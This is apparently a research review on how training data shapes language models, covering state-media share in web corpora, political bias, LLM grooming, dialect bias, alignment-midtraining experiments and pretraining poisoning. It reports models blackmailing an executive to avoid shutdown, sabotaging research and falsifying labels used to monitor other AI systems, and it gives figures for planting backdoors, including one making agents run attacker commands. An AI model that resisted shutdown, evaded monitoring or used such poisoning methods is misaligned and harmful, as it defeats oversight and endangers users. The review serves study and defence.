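Publishers also affect the balance by allowing or blocking web crawlers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a large public web corpus, for pages from state-owned or state-backed news outlets. These made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. But the share of them from government-controlled outlets, rather than independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% to 93%. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when independent outlets began to opt out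 of crawling. Their page counts fell several-fold, while those of controlled outlets changed far less.

The 93% figure depends partly on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings had just moved the agency behind Voice of America from "independent" to "controlled". With 2022 ratings, the figure still rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on that change.

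State outlets supply a much larger share of the pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. A high share doesn't necessarily mean propaganda, since the 6.8% of Māori pages that come from state outlets are all from independent broadcasters. In Uyghur, controlled outlets supply a little over half of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all pages.

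Counting pages by web address misses text that other sites copy. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for matching passages. It compared 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public corpus, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

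The overall figure of 1.64% understates the possible influence on political answers. Among documents that mention particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%. A model answering a question about the Central Committee draws mostly on text about that body, so the corpus-wide average is a poor measure of what it learned on the subject.

### Do the answers match the text?

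For some open models, researchers can measure the political leaning of the training text and of the model's answers separately, then compare them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, whose corpora barely overlap. They sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each pretraining or midtraining corpus and used two language models, with a tie-breaking rule, to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, by 1.77 to 1 in OLMo 3's pretraining text and 2.55 to 1 in Pythia's. OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples contained less political content, but their ratio was 6.28 to 1. The labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the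 true ratios may be higher.

The team next measured support for eight policies, such as stricter limits on migration and a larger welfare state. For a corpus, the score on each policy was

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O},$$

where $S$ is the number of documents in favour and $O$ the number against. For a model, the team used 239 statements from European voting guides, each in 72 versions, and collected 30 answers to each version. Across the eight policies, the models' scores correlated with their corpora's at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3 the figure was already 0.92 before any post-training. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, because the model gave many unusable answers.

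The correlation of 0.88 is limited evidence that the models' political leanings come from their training corpora, because it rests on only eight policies and the corpora are very similar. The corpora's scores correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model should match a corpus it never saw almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues call the result "associative rather than causal".

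An earlier study shows the same difficulty with different questions. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) took 32 US Supreme Court cases, retrieved documents about each from public corpora, and had a language model score how far each document supported the ruling. The answers of two versions of the original OLMo correlated with Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.63 and 0.57. Yet six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training corpus is secret. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, showed no significant correlation with any of the three corpora the researchers highlight, perhaps because its political leanings came from text in other languages.

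The two studies disagree about post-training. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' answers and their post-training data, whereas Ceron and colleagues found their highest figure, 0.96, between OLMo 3's fine-tuning examples and the model fine-tuned on them. But the base model was already at 0.91 or above, so fine-tuning had little room to change the direction of the answers.

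### What happens when researchers change the text

Experiments that alter the training text can show causation, which correlations alone can't. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave existing models further pretraining on politically slanted text. The models' political leanings shifted, and models with different leanings then judged hate speech by different standards depending on its target. The slanted text consisted of ordinary, non-toxic opinions in unequal amounts, so a toxicity filter would leave it in place.

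Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Llama 2, a Meta model with 13 billion weights and little Chinese in its corpus. They further pretrained copies of the model, each on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web text containing neither. They then gave every copy the same English post-training, asked it questions about China in Chinese, and compared its answers with the original model's. A score of 50% would mean no change.

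After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The matched news and random web text moved the answers in the same direction, but less, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. The gap between the scripted news and the matched news is better evidence of what state scripting adds. After 64,000 examples, the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy, while the copy trained on random web text answered that it is.

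The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers, but it is less clear how much it has affected commercial models. Articles concentrated at the end of training, in a language the model hardly knew, probably have more effect than the same articles scattered through trillions of tokens. The large midtraining gains reported in *Olmo 3* also suggest this. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed a slant into ordinary pretraining text and found that some of it remained after instruction tuning (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*).

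For commercial models, Waight and colleagues had only indirect evidence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English, and nine assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions unrelated to China. The team also studied 37 countries that each contain over 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. GPT-3.5 is old, but the team says it replicated the audits on the newest models available at publication.

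The language gap could have other explanations. For example, Chinese text written without official involvement may also be more favorable to China than English text is. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) also found that a model's country of origin predicts its bias on American governance and foreign policy better than language does.

### The Pravda dispute

The influence that Waight and colleagues describe can reach AI models without anyone intending it, but the Pravda network may be a deliberate attempt to influence them. Its roughly 150 sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, argued that the sites seemed aimed more at chatbots than at human readers,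 a tactic now known as LLM grooming. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

A 2025 audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. Its researchers ran 13 prompts on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, four of which used them to support disinformation. All 34 came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers therefore attribute the links to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links across all kinds of prompts.

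That last step is doubtful. A network that wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects nobody else writes about, so a successful campaign could produce the same results. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. The audit still gives good reason to doubt that ordinary users see such claims a third of the time, especially as NewsGuard's report didn't include its full set of prompts.

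Neither count shows whether Pravda changed any model's weights, because the chatbots could search the web. Li and colleagues show that search results alone can change an answer. When they gave models a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved toward that country's claims without any further training. To separate the effect of training from that of search, researchers would have to ask the same questions with search off, or train models with and without the Pravda pages.

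Some developers already filter their data without waiting for such a test. The team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual model, filters Russian-language text by topic, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) argues that extra filtering of this one language is justified. The team is worried about Russian state propaganda in general, including anti-LGBT hate speech and justifications of the war against Ukraine, so its case for filtering doesn't depend on whether the Pravda network works.

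### What later training removes and what it hides

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested whether models judge people by dialect. Using a method from sociolinguistics, they showed models the same kind of statement in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the speaker without mentioning race. *Dialect vs Demographics* summarises their finding that the models produced comparatively positive stereotypes when a prompt named African Americans, but negative judgements when only the dialect pointed to race. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained on human feedback.

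Preference training may have this effect because raters can see some biases more easily than others. They will mark down an obviously insulting sentence about Black people. But if a model suggests a low-status job for somebody who writes in African American English, the answer looks harmless by itself. The bias appears only when someone compares many such answers with the model's answers to the same statements in standard English.

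Language models still show dialect bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested open and closed models of various sizes and found more bias when a model compares two dialects side by side. This matters for systems that rank job applicants against each other. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the test to Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, using judgements about housing, and found bias related to both race and prestige.

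Abdullah and Orji write that models "inherit" this bias, but testing a finished model can't show which stage it came from. The source may be the corpus or the reward models, which score answers during preference training in place of human judges. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with texts in African American English and often preferred the standard version.

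Judges can also introduce a political slant without anyone expressing a political opinion. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. These models gave left-leaning statements higher scores, even after the researchers removed explicitly political material. Differences in style between the true and false statements didn't explain most of this. However, some of the reward models were built on pretrained Pythia models, so the truthfulness data may have brought out a leaning they already had.

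### Why a corpus statistic doesn't predict a bias

A model can exaggerate its corpus before any post-training. Suppose that 64% of the documents on some question take the left-leaning side, which is about the ratio in OLMo 3's pretraining text, and that the model's probabilities match. If it samples its answers in proportion, it takes that side 64% of the time. Many systems sharpen the probabilities first. At a common setting, a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales them, and the figure becomes

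$$\frac{0.64^2}{0.64^2+0.36^2} \approx 0.76.$$

If the software always picks the likelier answer, it is 100%. The corpus and the weights are the same in all three cases.

The correlations in the political studies cannot show whether a model is more slanted than its corpus. If a corpus scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for slant on three policies and its model scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model is three times as slanted.

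A model's size also affects its bias. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared open models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a left-leaning bias in all of them, stronger in the larger ones. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) measured the sentiment that models attach to politicians and also found a stronger bias in the larger model in English. Models of different sizes in the same family usually share most of their training text, so the text alone can't explain the difference. But a larger model can also retain less of a slant. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning left about 40% of the inserted slant in the smallest model, which had 65 million weights, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

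Post-training can even reverse a bias that the training text would lead us to expect. In Hofmann and colleagues' results, GPT-4 gives positive answers when a prompt names African Americans, although anyone who had counted the hostile passages about them in its corpus would have predicted negative ones. That prediction would still be right for prompts written in African American English.

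## Whether dispositions learned from the corpus survive later training

Training on human feedback seems to have changed GPT-4's answers about African Americans when a prompt names them, but not when only their dialect appears. Post-training could affect dispositions, meaning a model's tendencies to choose one kind of action over another, in the same way. It would correct the model's conduct in the situations it covers and leave its conduct elsewhere as pretraining made it. To test this, researchers need models pretrained on different corpora but given the same post-training.

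Tice and colleagues trained such a set of models to test for self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model behaves badly because its corpus depicts AI systems behaving badly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises the same possibility for today's agents, whose training text often discusses AI escaping human control.

### Changing only what the corpus says about AI

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The team trained the unfiltered model on the text unchanged. For the filtered model, they removed any document that mentioned a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. They trained two more models on the unfiltered text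 plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AI misbehaves in one model's synthetic documents and behaves well in the other's.

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always provides something that would help an AI with almost any goal, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The team generated thousands of synthetic documents about scenarios similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but none for the other 1,503, which came from the textbook.

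The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Some models were trained on the synthetic documents only in midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. After post-training, every model had a system prompt (a standing instruction) describing it as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Before post-training | Before, held-out questions | After post-training | After, held-out questions |
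|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misbehaving AI, throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Misbehaving AI, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 42 | 38 |
| Misbehaving AI, at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Well-behaved AI, at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

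A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% doesn't mean it was inclined to misbehave nearly half the time. It may have barely told the options apart. It also had the strongest tendency to favour an option for its position, which pulls a score towards 50% because the team asked each question with the options in both orders. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence of anything. The drop to 9% is much stronger, and the similar drop on the held-out questions shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. (The same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, so this is transfer to new situations and not to a new kind of test.)

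### What was left after the same post-training

All the models then went through OLMo 3's fine-tuning and preference training, but not its reinforcement learning. This did not erase the differences due to the corpus. Afterwards, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model whose corpus included documents about well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time.

This is good evidence that a disposition can survive post-training, but the post-training wasn't aimed at the dispositions being tested. Its safety examples mostly concern users who ask for something dangerous or toxic, while the test concerns an AI's own deception and power-seeking. Without a system prompt, the model trained with good documents got a little worse during post-training, from 9% to 13%.

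Tice and colleagues also tested two Ai2 models of about the same size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, which were trained without added documents. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 scored 8% and OLMo 3 scored 13%. An ordinary training pipeline can evidently reach about the same result. However, these models also trained on different text, and OLMo 3 on far more of it, so it's hard to say which step was responsible.

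Surprisingly, the model with misbehaving AI throughout its corpus ended up better than the unfiltered one, scoring 21% against 34% (lower is better). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But part of the improvement came before post-training. The model's score fell sharply at the start of midtraining, while the proportion of bad documents stayed the same, and the team found no obvious error in the set-up to explain this. Chance could also have played a part, since there was only one training run per corpus.

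Bad documents did leave lasting damage when they came late. In real corpora, however, the web's writing about AI is spread through pretraining, like the documents in the condition that did no lasting harm. The filtered model gives a more direct estimate of the effect of natural writing about AI, and there the gap shrank from 14 points to 6 after post-training. Some of that gap may come from other text, since the filter also caught podcast chatter and articles on biology and the military.

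Good documents also worked when added late in training. With the system prompt, adding them only in midtraining gave about four fifths of the improvement that came from adding them throughout. Without a system prompt, it gave only about half. Adding half a billion tokens of them at the very end did better than adding them in midtraining, with or without the system prompt. A developer can therefore treat an existing model this way instead of pretraining a new one, though the model loses about 2 points on average across seven capability benchmarks. Starting later isn't always better, however. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested safety measures such as rewritten text and refusal examples, starting them at the beginning, 20% or 60% of the way through a run of 600 billion tokens, and found that starting partway produced the safest models in ordinary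 use.

Tice and colleagues favour adding good documents over removing bad ones. In a discussion of their work, they said they don't expect to recommend filtering out writing about AI, because a model that knew little about AI would be worse at helping with alignment research.

### What a choice between two actions can show

These questions measure which of two given actions a model picks. They don't test whether the model would think of the bad action on its own, or carry it out over many steps with access to email and files. The 6.9-billion-parameter models aren't capable enough for tests of that kind.

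The questions have clear answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time under the usual system prompt and 99% of the time when the team told it to answer as a misaligned AI would. But a capable model that was misaligned could identify the good answers just as easily and get a perfect score by choosing them to hide its misalignment. The test is more informative about small models, which probably can't plan this kind of deception.

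Other measurements in the same study support the later-training view. The documents produced some differences in personality tests for traits such as psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but post-training removed most of these differences. The good documents also didn't protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Kyle O'Brien, a co-author of the study, has since described "modestly positive" results from a method meant to fix this, but doesn't consider it ready for production.

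### Do models spring back?

If post-training only covers over what the corpus taught, further training might uncover it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that it does, and call this tendency elasticity. They start from the fact that a good predictor of text can also compress it, so that training on several datasets amounts to compressing them together. A model with limited room compresses best overall if it favours the largest dataset. From this they derive a rule for what happens when a little further training disturbs the model:

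$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training data, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure how far the model's predictions move away from each dataset. Two springs joined end to end follow the same rule, since the stiffer one stretches less when they are pulled. Tice and colleagues' models were trained on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and midtraining and 4 billion in fine-tuning, a ratio of nearly 140 to 1. A disturbance that moved such a model 0.001 away from its pretraining text would move it nearly 0.14 away from its fine-tuning examples.

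The order of the data makes a large difference in real training, but the derivation leaves it out by treating the model as if it had trained on all the data at once. Half a billion tokens about misbehaving AI at the very end raised the score before post-training from 45% to 74%, while eleven times as many tokens spread throughout raised it only to 51%. A dataset's size therefore can't fully explain its effect on a model.

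Ji and colleagues' experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, up to a point. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They also ran the experiment with positive film reviews followed by negative ones. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, but lost that behaviour faster and ended up worse. The decline then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (they compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

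They also saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each to imitate the others. Imitating an earlier version gave a lower loss than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions used different target texts, so one set may have been easier to predict.

The first experiment is hard to interpret because unsafe examples teach unsafe answers, whatever the pretraining text contained. A model that gives unsafe answers afterwards may have reverted to behaviour from pretraining or learned it from the new examples. Further training on harmless data is a better test because the data contains no examples of bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, and the misalignment scores stayed roughly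 the same as after post-training.

That reversed Tice and colleagues' December 2025 report that harmless fine-tuning moved models back towards their scores at the end of midtraining. The newer result deserves more weight, but it comes from one mixture of data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the fine-tuning examples that most revive old behaviour are those furthest from what the aligned model would have predicted. Tice and colleagues reused multiple-choice material from midtraining, much of which may have been too familiar to change the weights much.

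### Why Claude blackmailed people in tests

Anthropic believes that its commercial model Claude Opus 4 reverted to behavior learned in pretraining. In a fictional test from 2025, a model with access to a company's email discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, and other companies' models did so too, including GPT-4.1 in 80% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

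In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* described two hypotheses. Either post-training rewards had accidentally encouraged such behaviour, or it came from the pretrained model and post-training had failed to discourage it enough. A longer technical post, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), divided the first hypothesis in two, because the fault could have been in the training meant to make Claude harmless or the training meant to make it capable.

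Anthropic now considers the pretrained model "largely responsible" for Claude 4's misbehaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training consisted of chat without tools, so it didn't cover situations such as an agent working unsupervised with access to a company's email. When Anthropic ran a smaller version of its post-training on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

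In another test, which gives the AI a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it as similar stories in its pretraining data continue, especially when nothing links the character to the Claude of its safety training. Because only the name differed, this is their most direct evidence that the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining.

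The researchers also trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that behave well, then fine-tuned it as before. The model misbehaved less. This shows that stories can change the expectations a model starts with, but it doesn't show which documents created those expectations.

The evidence for ruling out capability training as a cause is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues reject both versions of the first hypothesis partly because alignment kept improving during reinforcement learning. But that experiment used harmlessness tasks, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misbehaviour, so it can't show how rewarding a model for finishing a coding job affects its alignment.

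### What fixed it

Anthropic first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations much like those in three tests of misbehaviour (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). The average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers in the transcripts also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%.

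Conversations in which the *user* faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice did about as well as the best of these with 3 million tokens, one twenty-eighth as many. They also did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The quality of their answers mattered a great deal. Without a final rewrite by Claude to make each answer fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave), the rate was 19%.

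These are all post-training data, so they support part of the later-training view even if Anthropic is right about the source. A small amount of later training overrode a disposition from the corpus once that training addressed the right kind of reasoning.

Documents written like pretraining text also helped. A large set that discussed the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the documents weren't written around the test. Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to add a kind and steadfast AI, but this worked far less well than documents about specific high-stakes choices. Anthropic's stories may have done better because they spell out a character's reasons, but the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

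To test whether the gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, three of which had trained on the constitutional documents. The versions that started out better stayed ahead. The tasks again targeted harmlessness, so this shows that the gains survive further training toward the same goal. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its tasks rewarded cheating.

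### The science-fiction explanation

The Next Web reported that Anthropic had traced the blackmail to science fiction, and quoted its researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That quotation isn't in the main text of either post. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, and neither post describes a model pretrained without science fiction. Tice and colleagues came closest to that experiment, but their filter removed news and technical writing about AI along with the fiction.

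Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test. Haiku 4.5 was trained on imitations of the test, so its score is weak evidence of a general change. Sonnet 4.5 was also trained on imitations of the test, and although its blackmail rate was near zero, it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did.

Newer models may have learned about the test scenario from the web and recognise it. Kutasov and colleagues rule this out only for Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic pretrained before publishing the scenario. A test that was new to the models would be more informative, and in July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified the labels used to monitor other AI systems.

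## Poisoning: how few planted documents change a model

Tice and colleagues shifted their models' choices with synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text, or several billion tokens. A developer can add that much to its own corpus, but an outsider who wants to change a commercial model can plant far less. The danger from outsiders therefore depends on how little planted text is enough to change a model.

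Poisoning can spread a false claim or a preference to everyone who uses the model. A backdoor has a narrower effect, because the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, and then does what the attacker wanted.

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. The planted documents change how the model responds to text containing the trigger, but the model still learns from the rest of the corpus to handle other text normally. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with backdoors and found that the largest averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

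### How planted text reaches a corpus

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale data was practical, and estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into models from Anthropic's Claude family and found that later safety training often failed to remove them, particularly from larger models. But they did this by fine-tuning the models on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining, so it remained unclear whether an outsider could insert a backdoor by poisoning web data.

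*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) applied the Wikipedia estimate to the first OLMo. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of that model's corpus, so an attacker could control up to 0.27% of the corpus. In OLMo 3, Wikipedia's share is only 0.04%, and the same calculation gives 0.0026%, about a hundredth of the earlier figure. Because the newer corpus is so large, that is still about 154 million tokens.

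Most of a corpus comes from ordinary web pages, and some of these carry text written by people who don't own them. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted this way would end up in training data. They took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl snapshot, simulated the planting instead of doing it on live sites, and ran the results through OLMo 3's web filters. About 3.4% of pages had a place for such text. On those pages, 71.9% of the planted passages survived the step that turns a web page into plain text, and 5.5% of the survivors passed the filters:

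$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the corpus would have to try some 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated tools could manage that. The estimated success rate may be too high, because some sites have defences against bots that a saved copy of the page doesn't show. It also applies to only one developer's filters. Another route they tested got no documents into the corpus.

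### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

Zhang and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the corpus. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, and in their main experiments 0.1% of those tokens were poison. At that rate, an attacker would need a billion tokens to poison a trillion-token corpus. If an attack's success depends on the share of poison, developers protect their models just by training on more text.

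In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions argued that the number of poisoned documents matters instead. They pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained some models on half or twice as much clean text, and ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

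The backdoor was a harmless one that made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team could measure this during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They used perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text a lower probability. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

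The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. A model with $N$ weights trains on about $20N$ tokens, which makes the poisoned share

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{20N} = \frac{21{,}000}{N}.$$

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
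| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| OLMo 3's pretraining text (not tested) | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% |

The share fell more than twentyfold between the smallest and largest models, and the backdoor worked equally well.

A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the rare trigger, so even a billion more of them would give the model no example of it followed by normal text. By contrast, every page that warns against mixing bleach and vinegar contradicts a tip to clean with both. Extra clean documents can still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because all text adjusts the same weights. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution by clean data.

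They found the same pattern in other settings. They resumed the pretraining of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The backdoor's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. At every size, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make the language switch succeed more than 80% of the time.

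The results from Graf and colleagues can serve as a rough independent check, because their models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the same poisoned share meant more poisoned tokens for a larger model. Their planted text favoured one company over another. A model with 65 million weights and 0.01% poison was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference for the favoured company rose by 9.5 percentage points before fine-tuning. A model with 709 million weights and 0.001% poison was trained on about 280,000, and its preference rose by 11.1 points. The effects are close although the shares differ tenfold. With ten times as much poison in each, the rises were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved a 150-million-weight model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, by 11.2.

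The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo took between 20 and 90 examples, depending on how much the training procedure adjusted the model after each one. Souly and colleagues claim that the number needed for a given effect hardly grows with the size of the corpus, and the evidence for that is strong within the range they tested.

### A backdoor that acts

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor much more harmful than one that produces gibberish. Their models were agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and the backdoor made an agent issue a command that would let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. They pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, then put every model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

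The team tested two kinds of trigger: text that could appear naturally in the intended victim's own requests, and a rare string that the attacker would have to get in front of the agent. They gave each finished agent about 1,000 prompts containing a trigger, ran each prompt 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

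| Model size | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues defend counting this way because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care which user is affected. The single-try rate is the right figure for a single request, and it is about half at the largest size and under 2% with the rare trigger.

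Repeated tries also help the attacker less than one might expect. If every try had an independent 10.9% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed with probability

$$1-(1-0.109)^{32} \approx 97.5\%.$$

The middle-sized model's actual figure was 51.9%. The successes must cluster in particular prompts and training runs, and many prompts never set off the backdoor.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the malicious command. They never issued it on an ordinary set of command-line tasks, and they issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts on copies of the rare-trigger prompts with the trigger removed. Clean models never issued it on any prompt.

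Success rose with model size, but this doesn't settle whether count or share matters. All three sizes trained on the same amount of poison and the same amount of clean text, so neither quantity varied. A better comparison comes from some extra runs of the largest model with less poison and the rare trigger. In one training run, 0.1% poison gave a success rate of 20.0% over 32 tries. With 0.01% the rate was 0.8%, and with 0.0005% it was 1.4%. (The last two are probably the wrong way round by chance, since the team trained only one model at each level.)

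The lowest level amounts to 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues used slightly less text to produce gibberish reliably at every model size, so a similar amount of poison achieved far less when the effect was more complicated and had to survive post-training. At the 0.1% level, Hu and colleagues' corpus contained some 500,000 poisoned documents, so the 92.7% from one study can't be attributed to the 250 documents used in the other.

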